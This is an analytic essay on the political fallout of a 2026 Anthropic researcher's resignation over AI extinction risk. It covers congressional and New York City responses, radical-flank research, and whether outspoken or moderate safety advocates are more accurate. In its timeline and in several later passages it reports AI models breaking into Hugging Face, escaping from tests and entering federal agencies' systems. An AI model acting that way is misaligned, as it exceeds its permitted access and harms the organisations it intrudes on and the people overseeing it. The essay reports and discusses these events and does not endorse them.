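Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within three days of the resignation, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. According to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from lab staff and included lawmakers who seldom argue forcefully about AI.

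Members of Congress wanted different things. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill that would require developers to include a "kill switch" that people could use. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee on AI. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress. Her fellow Republican Nathaniel Moran wanted cautious rules that would still let AI flourish.

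Some of this work had begun before Coxon said anything, and the resignation gave the lawmakers behind it an audience. Senator Ted Cruz, asked about AI on television that week, mentioned a bill he was writing with the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had said in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that Representative Lori Trahan had also recently introduced a bill on advanced models.

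Congress had little time to act on the three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Solender reported that the House would sit for only four more days before the November elections, and that Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers. Many Democrats talked about AI as something to take up in 2027. By early December, Congress had not passed any of the three bills.

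The British politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence and wrote to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. City AM quoted the letter as saying that reactions ranged from fear of "the end of humanity" to suspicion of "marketing hype", and that governments had to step in either way. His argument for acting therefore did not depend on whether Coxon was sincere.

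New York City moved faster than Congress, though it has much less power over the labs. Its council's October 5 hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had arranged for Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, to testify alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The insiders warned the council about the technology and asked for more oversight (ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026)).

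OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, while the other three companies at the hearing sent policy staff. One report was headlined *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing* (McDonough, 2026).

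One of the council's bills would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines the city recovers from violations they report. Paying people to speak usually makes them less believable, because insincere people then have more to gain by speaking. This bill largely avoids that problem, since a false report would not normally lead to a fine. But it would not have helped Coxon, who did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a law. Other bills would let people sue developers over some harms and require outside checks on some systems before anyone used them in the city.

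Menin also invited current lab employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). An employee who spoke confidentially could inform the council without giving up their job, but the public would learn less and would have no sacrifice by which to judge the employee.

"I very much feel like I'm still shouting into the wind," Coxon told an audience of about 200 at Stanford University on November 9 (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). He wanted people to pressure national governments because he thought protests against individual companies achieved less. He also thought most people who oppose AI do so for the wrong reasons, such as its effect on the climate.

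### Why nobody can isolate the effect

Coxon resigned in the middle of an unusually eventful few months:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| July 28 | Lab employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Late July to September | Anthropic and Meta report that their models also escaped from tests |
| September 6 | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for voluntary slowing and binding rules |
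| September 8 | OpenAI announces that an unreleased model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics; Coxon resigns |
| September 9 | OpenAI asks for mandatory national safety rules |
| Late September | News breaks that AI agents entered the systems of several federal agencies |
| October 5 | New York City holds its hearing |

Any of these events could have worried a legislator. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) also reported that data centers, electricity bills and jobs had already made AI a central issue in the November elections. Chen linked the New York hearing to the break-ins by AI agents, though Menin also praised whistleblowers.

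There is good evidence that the warning drew attention in the short term, because many lawmakers mentioned it within hours or days and had not reacted so widely to earlier ones. The evidence that it affected laws is much weaker, because several bills were already under way and the later break-ins gave lawmakers new reasons to support them.

The effects of the summer's incidents and the resignation may also have multiplied each other. Suppose the incidents alone would have led 10 members of Congress to demand new rules, the resignation alone would have led 5, and the two together led 40. In this invented case, 25 of the 40 spoke up only because both things had happened, so they can't be credited to either one alone. The same resignation might have seemed eccentric a year earlier, but by this time models had just hacked real companies without anyone asking them to, which Marks cited in his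 reply to Coxon.

Opinion polls, unlike a count of views, could show whether Coxon changed minds, but only if pollsters asked the same question just before September 8 and again soon after. Even then, a rise in worry might be due to Pachocki's warning two days earlier or to OpenAI's announcement on the same day as the post.

The investor Azeem Azhar proposed a test that has a similar problem. Deutscher quoted him as saying that if Anthropic was honest, the risk of extinction had "better appear on their S-1". By early October The Straits Times had reported in a headline that Anthropic's filing warned of "existential risks to humanity". But securities law gave Anthropic good reason to include such a warning whatever its executives believed.

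### Reasons to discount a resignation

People who resign in alarm are not typical of their colleagues. If 1,000 researchers estimated the danger and their errors followed a bell curve, the most alarmed would usually overestimate it by more than three times the typical error, even if the group were right on average. Listeners who heard only from that person would overestimate the danger too. This is a good reason not to treat Coxon's view as the average view at a lab, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. The least worried employee would be just as unrepresentative.

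Publicity is a reward as well as a means of warning people. Within ten weeks of resigning, Coxon had a worldwide audience, a place on the council's witness list and his own Stanford event. He could not have known that his post would spread so far, since news of most earlier resignations had not. The next person to resign will know it is possible. That raises the gain to an insincere speaker in the inequality, so a later resignation with the same financial cost should persuade people somewhat less.

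Forlini complained that Coxon's post left the public anxious without explaining what anyone should do. By November, Coxon was telling a Stanford audience that governments should let developers use no more than 5% of AI computing power for training models, and that an international agency could monitor chips to enforce the limit. Experts can criticize a proposal this specific, but it reached far fewer people than his warning had. His resignation is also not evidence that the limit would work.

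Some listeners do not find extreme predictions believable. The top Democrat on one committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that, in the lawmaker's experience, people who made such extreme forecasts usually lost credibility. Giving up shares doesn't answer this objection, because the lawmaker doubted Coxon's judgment, not his sincerity. The lawmaker still thought Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a select committee on it. The lawmaker asked for anonymity to speak candidly, so reputation limits what people say openly when they hear warnings about AI as well as when they give them.

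### Leaving or arguing from inside

A lab that loses its worried employees may become more reckless. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a declining organization can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. The members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organization loses the people most likely to improve it.

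The people whose resignations would be most newsworthy are often the ones who could do the most by staying. Coxon left and complained loudly, but Anthropic probably lost little internal criticism when he went, because a pretraining researcher with four months at the company has limited influence. If Hubinger left, the company would lose the head of its alignment science work, and his replacement might worry less about AI risk.

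Critics who stay can also lose influence. Hirschman discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, listened politely and discounted what they said because it was predictable. A lab could do the same with a safety researcher who warns of extinction at every meeting.

An employee who stays also has to think about the company when writing in public. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he decided to take a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He spoke only for himself, but shared the post with communications staff at both organizations before publishing it. Someone who has left doesn't have to show anyone a draft, although confidentiality agreements still apply.

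Hirschman also argued that voice works better when managers know that people might leave. Coxon's complaint at Stanford fits this idea. He said that labs "only give lip service to slowing down" to avoid a mass exodus of staff. If he is right, the threat of exit has changed only what the companies say. But Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause some training while they investigated the summer's incidents, which is more than lip service. Nolan also reported that OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on August 28, so the pause was far from general.

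### The warning and its confirmation

Much of what Coxon said was not new. Nolan recalled a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, and at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is close to the second figure. Hinton and Kokotajlo had resigned with similar fears years earlier.

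In his most quoted sentence, Coxon wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Giving up his shares could prove only what he believed, not what the others did. Hubinger and Marks supplied evidence about the others by saying that they believed something similar, though Hubinger's estimate covered a decade and not just the next few years.

Their replies were also more surprising. Listeners expect a person who resigns in protest to criticize the company, but they don't expect its head of alignment science to agree a few weeks before a planned share sale. Extinction warnings can also serve as advertising, but an admission that the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence is much harder to explain that way. Lab employees also rarely express such doubts about their employer's methods in public.

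Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they gave up less than Coxon did and are easier to suspect of taking part in a marketing stunt. Coxon is harder to suspect because he had given up his Anthropic shares, but he had spent only four months at the company and might have misjudged his colleagues. The accounts are more convincing together than alone because each makes up for the other's weakness.

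The confirmation was the more informative part for anyone who wanted to know what lab employees believe. It might never have reached many people without the resignation, which gave Hubinger and Marks something to reply to and a very large audience. Still, two replies can't establish how common their views are. Anthropic could easily check Marks's claim that worry increases with seniority by surveying staff anonymously, and could publish the results without revealing anything useful to a rival.

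## Whether outspoken groups help or hurt cautious ones

A blunt warning can also help or hurt more cautious groups. Dozens of members of Congress called for action after Coxon resigned, and some of them may have become more willing to meet policy groups that were already asking for modest AI rules. But a legislator who thought Coxon was hysterical may have become less willing to listen to anyone who worries about AI, including a group that only wants companies to hire outside auditors.

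Researchers who study protest use the term "radical flank effect" when a movement's radicals raise or lower support for its moderates. If the effect is usually positive, cautious groups have a selfish reason to want outspoken ones around. If it is usually negative, outspoken groups hurt cautious ones and have to do enough good in other ways to make up for it.

### Why MIRI chose to be blunt

MIRI wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and in 2024 it gave three reasons for saying so openly. The first was that many other groups were already building coalitions and making compromises, while few spoke candidly. The second was that audiences are numb to ordinary political talk and know when someone is manipulating them. The third, which MIRI thought was probably the most important, was that a mild argument could not justify measures as drastic as the ones it wanted.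 A legislator who expects AI to cause a few accidents may vote for reporting rules but would have no reason to halt the industry.

Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, stay well within the Overton window and avoid losing credibility by sounding weird. MIRI decided it could bear being discounted or uninvited for a while if it kept a reputation for straight talk. It admitted it was fairly new to policy work and was very likely making some mistakes.

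The first reason has weakened since 2024. The third still holds for a group that wants a shutdown, but a group that wants audits can argue for them on other grounds. Neither reason shows that MIRI's bluntness helps anyone else. MIRI's one claim of that kind was that having drastic measures in the Overton window would help a lot, even if they were not universally popular.

### Soares's case for courage

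MIRI's president, Nate Soares, wants people in cautious groups to be blunt too. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argued that listeners tend to treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker describes the threat as obvious and serious.

Soares used "courage" to mean naming the problem one really fears, which can be done politely. For example, someone could tell a senator that the race to superintelligence is ridiculously risky, then offer to work together on other matters. Soares considered it cowardly for someone who mainly fears superintelligence to talk only about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

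He had seen this happen at a dinner with an elected official, where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iranians learn to build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out was a much bigger worry, and that it could start in as little as three years. Advisers can evidently misjudge what an official is ready to hear, though one dinner doesn't show how often they do.

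Soares's main evidence came from asking people to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of the about seven national security professionals he approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but at that point none would do so in public.

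Soares reported these gaps himself. The endorsements show that a very blunt book can win respectable supporters, but nobody offered the same people a milder book for comparison. The private praise from members of Congress fits Kuran's account of hidden opinions, and it also means the book had not yet made those members feel safe enough to agree publicly.

Soares also disagreed with a friend about SB 1047, the California AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The friend, who had helped write the bill, thought it failed because it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians had mistaken AI regulation for a burden on an ordinary industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask companies for annual reports. He accepted that the veto could not settle the argument, since each of them had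 interpreted it to fit what they already believed. The friend later found the book's endorsements surprising, but cautioned that speaking boldly might not have worked in 2023 even though it did in 2025.

One person who replied to Soares agreed that speakers should not sound ashamed, but warned against treating a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't find it obvious. The listener may suspect the speaker takes them for an idiot, and may not feel free to object. Another reader thought many people have learned to ignore anyone who asks them to worry about a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Soares answered that people who think the danger is substantial do a lot of damage by arguing as if it were tiny.

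### Contrast and contamination

Suppose one group asks Congress for outside audits of AI companies, and another asks for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. A legislator who has heard about the proposed ban may find the audits more reasonable, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Or the legislator may decide that everyone who worries about AI secretly wants a ban and that audits are the first step toward it, which hurts the more moderate group. Psychologists call this assimilation.

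An outspoken group can help a cautious one with some listeners and hurt it with others. Suppose the outspoken group calls for a ban, the cautious group calls for audits, and half of all legislators would support audits if they had never heard of the ban. Hearing about the ban raises support for audits to 55% among legislators who see the groups as separate and lowers it to 40% among those who lump them together. Total support rises only if more than two-thirds of legislators see the groups as separate. Opponents of audits therefore have a reason to claim that the two groups are the same.

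### Radical tactics and radical demands

The best-known experiments found that a radical group can increase support for a moderate one by contrast. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) asked 2,772 people to read about two groups in the same movement. The first group had either moderate or radical demands and used either moderate or radical tactics, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to read one of the four versions. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it.

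The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights. The radical demand was that humans stop eating or using any animal products, and the radical tactics included blocking traffic, dousing streets with blood and entrails, and sometimes advocating violence. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate change. The radical demand was to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and the radical activists damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

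Radical tactics by one group raised average support for a moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and from 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale in the second. Radical demands had no significant effect on that support in either experiment. Simpson and his co-authors suspect that the public judges how radical a group is mostly by its actions, because groups word their demands carefully to make a good impression.

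Radical demands did hurt the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, they cut its support from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the loss that radical tactics caused.

This matters for AI because MIRI has a radical agenda and moderate tactics. It writes books and gives interviews, and in its 2024 strategy it ruled out investing in protests. The most relevant comparison in the experiments is therefore between the two versions in which the first group behaved peacefully and only its demands differed. Support for the moderates was slightly higher when those demands were radical (5.12 instead of 4.90 in the first experiment and 70.2 instead of 68.4 in the second), but differences this small could easily be due to chance. If the four versions had about equal numbers of readers, the result of the second experiment, on climate, is compatible with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain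 of more than 5.

The best-known positive result does not directly support the claim that stating unpopular views helps moderates, though it shows no sign of harm. Simpson and colleagues also warned that their design may have made participants more likely to contrast the two groups, because they read about them in quick succession. Someone who hears about a radical group in March and a moderate one in June may remember only that activists on the subject are extreme. The experiments also did not include political opponents trying to link the two groups.

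### Later tests of radical tactics

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two similar studies that used invented newspaper articles. In both, the radical group used violence but did not demand more than the moderate group. In the British study, 485 people read about students protesting against a university's decision to serve less sustainable food. The peaceful group got more support when the other group was violent. In the American study, 455 people read about a campaign against fracking. Support for the peaceful group did not rise significantly overall, but it did rise among people who already sympathized with the cause. The violent group got less support when the article also described a peaceful one.

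In *Replication of The Radical Flank*, Kane (2025) repeated the British study with 127 Americans and found almost no difference in support for the peaceful group. This makes an effect as large as the original unlikely, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

*They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment, suggests that results vary with what moderates say about radicals. A radical group raised support for the moderates only when the moderates distanced themselves from its actions instead of endorsing them. People then saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more.

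The largest of these experiments found no benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes how a representative sample of French citizens responded after reading about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger reductions for more extreme actions.

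Evidence from a real protest is more favorable. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey taken before and after the British group Just Stop Oil protested on the M25, the motorway around London. According to an earlier write-up, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose by 2.6 percentage points, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support Friends of the Earth more. But the write-up also reported signs of polarization among people who had felt little connection to moderate climate groups beforehand. The survey had no comparison group that missed the protest, so other news that week could explain some of the change.

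| Test | People | What the radicals did | Support for the moderates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | Blocked traffic; some urged violence | Rose from 5.01 to 5.25 out of 7 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | Damaged property, threw stones | Rose from 69 to 73 out of 100 |
| Dasch and colleagues, UK | 485 | Harassed people, injured a guard | Rose from 3.36 to 4.12 out of 7 |
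| Dasch and colleagues, US | 455 | Rioted, destroyed property | No significant change (3.56 to 3.83 out of 7) |
| Kane | 127 | As in the UK study | No significant change |
| *They’re going too far* | 1,407 | Took radical climate action | Rose only if the moderates distanced themselves |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 | Occupied, blocked or damaged property | No evidence of a rise |
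| Ostarek and colleagues | 1,415 | Protested on a motorway | Rose from 50.3% to 52.9% of people |

Researchers also disagree about whether extreme protest damages the cause itself. *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reports that extreme protest reduced support for the movement in six experiments, and for its central aim in five of them. But two newer studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK, found that disruptive climate protests alienated people from the activists and not from climate action, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

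A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found that radicals can either strengthen or weaken moderates, and that harm seems more likely when the radicals use violence. The University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics* summarizes that review and a study of German news. In that study, journalists covering Last Generation, a group known for blocking roads, mostly wrote about extremism and crime. They paid more attention to the protesters' demands when covering Fridays for Future, a milder group. An organization that only writes and speaks gives reporters less to cover apart from its demands. That probably protects more cautious groups from the worst damage to their reputations, but it also gets the organization less attention.

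The Austrian result poses a problem for cautious AI groups. MIRI believes that many staff at these groups privately agree with its views. If so, they could benefit from distancing themselves from MIRI only by denying something they believe, which would be preference falsification. A group that thinks a ban is a mistake can honestly say so and may benefit. One that privately favors a ban can truthfully say that it is working on audits, but this may not separate it from MIRI clearly enough to bring the same benefit.

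### How people respond to warnings about AI

Tests of AI messages measure something slightly different, whether a frank warning persuades the people who hear it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about Soares's book. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35. Listeners estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad if nobody restrained the companies. The median estimate rose from around 50% before the event to around 70% afterwards.

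Most of the 89 people who answered both surveys did not change their estimate. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it. Newcomers changed their estimates most often. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Bluntness did not put this audience off, but its members had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the survey. Comparing this audience with one that heard a softer talk would have better tested whether bluntness helped.

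Studies that compared several messages found that talking about extinction was a poor way to motivate the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 people in which the risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* draws a similar conclusion from a randomized trial that Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The trial measured how willing people were to act after learning about different harms from AI.

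Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives more detail about why people resist. In late July, the firm told conservative and liberal focus groups that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt. The argument worked fairly well on the liberals but did not convince the conservatives.

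In August the firm replaced those warnings with the story of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, including by admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the change in reactions. The firm also published no numbers.

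Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, such as mandatory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. That helps cautious groups, which can win support for those policies without convincing anyone that extinction is likely. It is less helpful to a group that wants a worldwide shutdown, because that group needs people to believe the danger is large enough to justify one.

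These tests measured what moves people, not whether the speaker is being candid. A group that cares about jobs can talk about them without hiding anything. But if its staff mainly fear extinction and talk about jobs because the subject tests well, listeners don't learn what the staff fear most. The group could open with jobs, as Engagious recommends, and then describe the larger danger without understating it.

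### Does anyone steer the Overton window?

MIRI wrote that it wanted to shatter the Overton window, the range of positions that sound acceptable, rather than shift it. The researcher David Manheim objects that no one controls the window. Companies, journalists, elections and accidents all affect it, and no group can reliably predict how its own statements will combine with these other influences. A demand for a ban could make audits look moderate, or it could make opponents organize earlier and make audits look suspicious too.

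Calls to pause AI development have certainly become more acceptable in politics. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Bernie Sanders asked Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to "Pause AI development", a demand that few politicians would have made when MIRI published its strategy. But he based the request on the companies' past promises to stop at a critical threshold and on the CIA director's comparison of AI models to digital nuclear weapons. MIRI had argued for a halt for years and may have made it easier to ask for one, but no one can separate its influence from the effects of models becoming far more capable and, in some cases, recently hacking real companies.

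Manheim's objection also applies to people who soften their statements to protect the Overton window. An adviser who avoids the word "extinction" so that a bill will seem normal is predicting how officials will react, and may be as wrong as the guests at Soares's dinner. If nobody can predict how a statement will affect the window, speakers have less reason to understate or exaggerate what they believe.

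It would also be dishonest for a group to demand a ban it doesn't want just to make audits look mild. Outspoken groups give listeners useful information only if they mean what they say. Once officials suspect that a group exaggerates its demands as a bargaining tactic, they will discount sincere demands too.

### Can cautious groups do harm?

Most of the debate about radical flanks is over whether the radicals do harm, but Simon Lermen, who works on AI safety, has argued that moderates may do harm by making reckless projects look safe. If respected safety experts advise a lab, test its models and speak of it politely, outsiders may conclude that its plans are reasonable, while the experts may privately think only that the lab is somewhat less reckless than its rivals.

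Whether experts give a lab cover depends on what they are free to publish. METR has publicly criticized one of Anthropic's risk reports, and outsiders would know much less about the company's progress without METR's November assessment. Lermen's argument applies better to an adviser who can't disclose objections but whom the lab can still name. An outspoken group can limit the damage by asking what such advisers have agreed not to say.

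The argument also assumes that labs need moderates to look respectable. If investors and governments would support a lab anyway, safety experts who refuse to work with it give up their influence without slowing it down. Experts who think the lab would lose support without them have a much stronger reason to stay away.

### Backlash against Anthropic

On October 5, 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, wrote to Amodei to complain of an "alarmist approach" to AI. He quoted Coxon's warning and Hubinger's estimate of the risk (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). He wrote that he could not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings in Anthropic while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction.

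Senator Moreno used two researchers' opinions against their chief executive, Amodei, which looks like contamination, but he could have written much the same letter if Coxon had said nothing. He also cited Amodei's own estimate of a 25% chance that AI would go "really, really badly", and a television interview in which Amodei agreed with Coxon about more than they disagreed on.

Moreno wanted Amodei to talk more about national security and how AI could defend Americans against the threats it creates. In effect, he was asking for guarded speech from a company that was about to sell shares and had much to lose by annoying a senator. A lab that receives letters like his has a reason to tell its employees to be quieter, even if it agrees with what they say.

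The letter is weaker evidence that blunt warnings hurt moderate proposals. Moreno also wrote that dealing with the risks of frontier AI did not mean pausing development or giving up America's lead, according to 李's Chinese-language report, *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*. So he still distinguished safety measures from a halt. We would need to know what he thought before September to blame the warnings for his position on regulation. Dozens of his colleagues had also reacted to the same warnings by demanding new rules.

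### Blame for violence

The 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home raises the question of who besides the attacker is to blame. Someone who believes that AI will soon kill everyone might decide that violence is justified, so people who give such warnings have a duty to reject violence clearly and to suggest lawful ways for worried listeners to act. That duty cannot fall only on campaigners and groups like MIRI, because Altman himself signed the 2023 statement on extinction and Hubinger made his estimate while working at Anthropic. If predicting catastrophe made a speaker responsible for an attack, the heads of the leading labs would share the responsibility.

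The flank experiments offer little guidance on attacks by people who belong to no organization, because they presented the violent and peaceful groups as separate organizations with different names. Opponents can link such an attack to whichever group they like. Groups can respond by distancing themselves, as the moderates did in the Austrian experiment. A group that has never favored violence can condemn it without hiding its beliefs, unlike a moderate group that disowns a ban it would privately welcome.

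## Whether outspoken people are more accurate

An outspoken group can help its cautious allies and still be wrong about AI. To give listeners an accurate estimate of the danger, a speaker must have good information, reason well from it, and report the conclusion without exaggerating or understating it. Freedom to speak directly helps only with the reporting.

Suppose the best evidence inside the labs supports a 10% chance of catastrophe. A blogger who has never seen that evidence says 30%. A lab researcher who has seen it, but loves the work, believes the risk is 2% and says so. A campaigner believes 10% but says 50% because alarm brings in donations. A company spokesman believes 10% but says only that the company takes safety seriously. Removing every limit on speech would improve only the spokesman's answer. The blogger and the researcher already say what they believe but are mistaken,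 and the campaigner is already free to say 10%.

### Shlegeris's case for moderates

Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that looks for fairly cheap ways for AI companies to reduce risk. People often told him that working with these companies had made moderates like him too friendly to the companies. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Shlegeris (2025) agreed that this happens but argued that moderates also have a large advantage in getting things right.

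Shlegeris called people radicals if they campaign for costly restrictions on AI, as MIRI and the protest group Pause AI do, and moderates if they push for small changes that companies might accept. Moderates in this sense can be very worried about AI. He himself described AI companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world".

He argues that a moderate who wants a lab to adopt a safeguard has to persuade an audience that knows how the lab's models work. These people notice mistakes and think less of anyone who bluffs. If they reject the argument, they usually explain why, so the moderate can look for better evidence or reconsider. The request is also specific, so the moderate can see whether the company carries it out.

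Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know much less about AI and spend little time on it. These audiences rarely catch technical errors, and they may find confident claims more persuasive than carefully qualified ones. Radicals also seldom learn whether their advocacy made anyone act, so an official who only pretends to agree can fool them. Shlegeris thought that this effect was pretty big and that people working on radical policy change often seemed sloppy and disconnected from reality.

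He had not settled on an overall opinion, and he didn't think the advantage was a strong reason to believe that moderates had the right strategy. He also thought that working inside an AI company, which he does not do, carried substantial risks to a person's judgment. His evidence was his own experience, and he did not compare moderates' and radicals' predictions with what happened.

### Replies from radicals

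A Pause AI volunteer who had left a career in machine learning said the description didn't match their experience. The group had recently campaigned over specific voluntary testing commitments that it said Google DeepMind had broken, and it had considered how the company's staff would feel about the campaign. The volunteer thought most thoughtful radicals saw the companies much as Shlegeris did, as complicated organizations full of people, but conceded that activists struggle to have two-way conversations with people at the labs. Activists can study the details on their own, but they miss the corrections that Shlegeris gets without effort.

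Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, replied that moderates had been badly wrong. He cited two estimates from Open Philanthropy. Its "bio anchors" forecasting method gave 2050 as the median date for AGI, and Joe Carlsmith's report estimated the risk from AI at 5%. Yudkowsky thought people in that circle had settled on these numbers because they sounded reasonable to one another. He also said that anyone who loves being an extremist goes wrong, and he did not claim that extremism makes people accurate.

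Yudkowsky also misdescribed Carlsmith's report, saying it gave only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI that acts on its own. Another commenter pointed out that the figure was for a narrower claim, that there would be strong incentives to build systems with a particular set of advanced planning abilities. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The commenter had thought the report was importantly wrong when it came out, and still did. This exchange is a small example of what Shlegeris described, because an informed reader caught the mistake within the discussion.

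Others pointed out that Shlegeris had defended moderate strategies, while Yudkowsky had attacked moderate beliefs. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can still help a lab improve its monitoring. The Open Philanthropy forecasters also weren't trying to persuade lab engineers, so their mistakes are weak evidence about people who are.

Yudkowsky considered the errors obvious. One commenter had thought about the same questions before 2020 and had not found the answers obvious. The commenter objected that people should get credit only for predictions they made in advance, because anyone can feel that an answer was clear all along once they know it. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that people can still learn from a bad argument which habits of thought to avoid, even if it would have fooled them at the time. Both points are reasonable, but only advance predictions help an outsider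 decide whom to trust.

### When the informed audience has a stake

Shlegeris's critics mostly did not address one weakness in his argument. Lab employees know a great deal about AI, but they have reasons to prefer some conclusions. They may look harder for mistakes in an argument that their work is dangerous than in one that it is safe. If they do, a moderate who talks to them every day will get the details right but slowly drop the conclusions they resist, even true ones.

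Some evidence suggests that standards are uneven. A former OpenAI researcher said there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Another former employee said that OpenAI's review of drafts affected which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company won't release. Reviews meant only to control what the company said could therefore also limit what its researchers learned.

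Three of the 17 specialists McLean interviewed in 2023 and early 2024 thought the safety community was too close to the leading companies. Researchers who work on solutions have a related conflict of interest, even outside the labs, because their income and status depend on those solutions being worth pursuing. This makes it harder for them to conclude that nothing will work in time and that development should stop.

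People who fear AI can also misread evidence. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, quoted researchers who compared studies of scheming AI with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. They warned that most AI safety researchers are sincerely concerned and may therefore see rogue behavior too readily, especially since a small, tight-knit group writes many of the papers. So a worried employee at a lab may feel pressure from an employer who prefers good news and from friends who expect bad news, and there is no reason to think the two pressures cancel out.

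### What free speakers gain from alarm

People who are independent of AI companies still depend on their funders or their audience. Coxon's warning got more than 100 million views, and a post explaining that the risk was uncertain and possibly modest would have got far fewer. A writer who notices which posts spread can gradually start making stronger claims without deciding to exaggerate.

Donors can have a similar effect. People who give to a group because they think time is short may give less if the group announces that there is more time than it expected. The group can keep them without lying, by publicizing each alarming result quickly and taking longer to examine each reassuring one. One critic of Pause AI complained that its web page on risks seemed to list every bad thing anyone had said about AI, and thought this carelessness could backfire.

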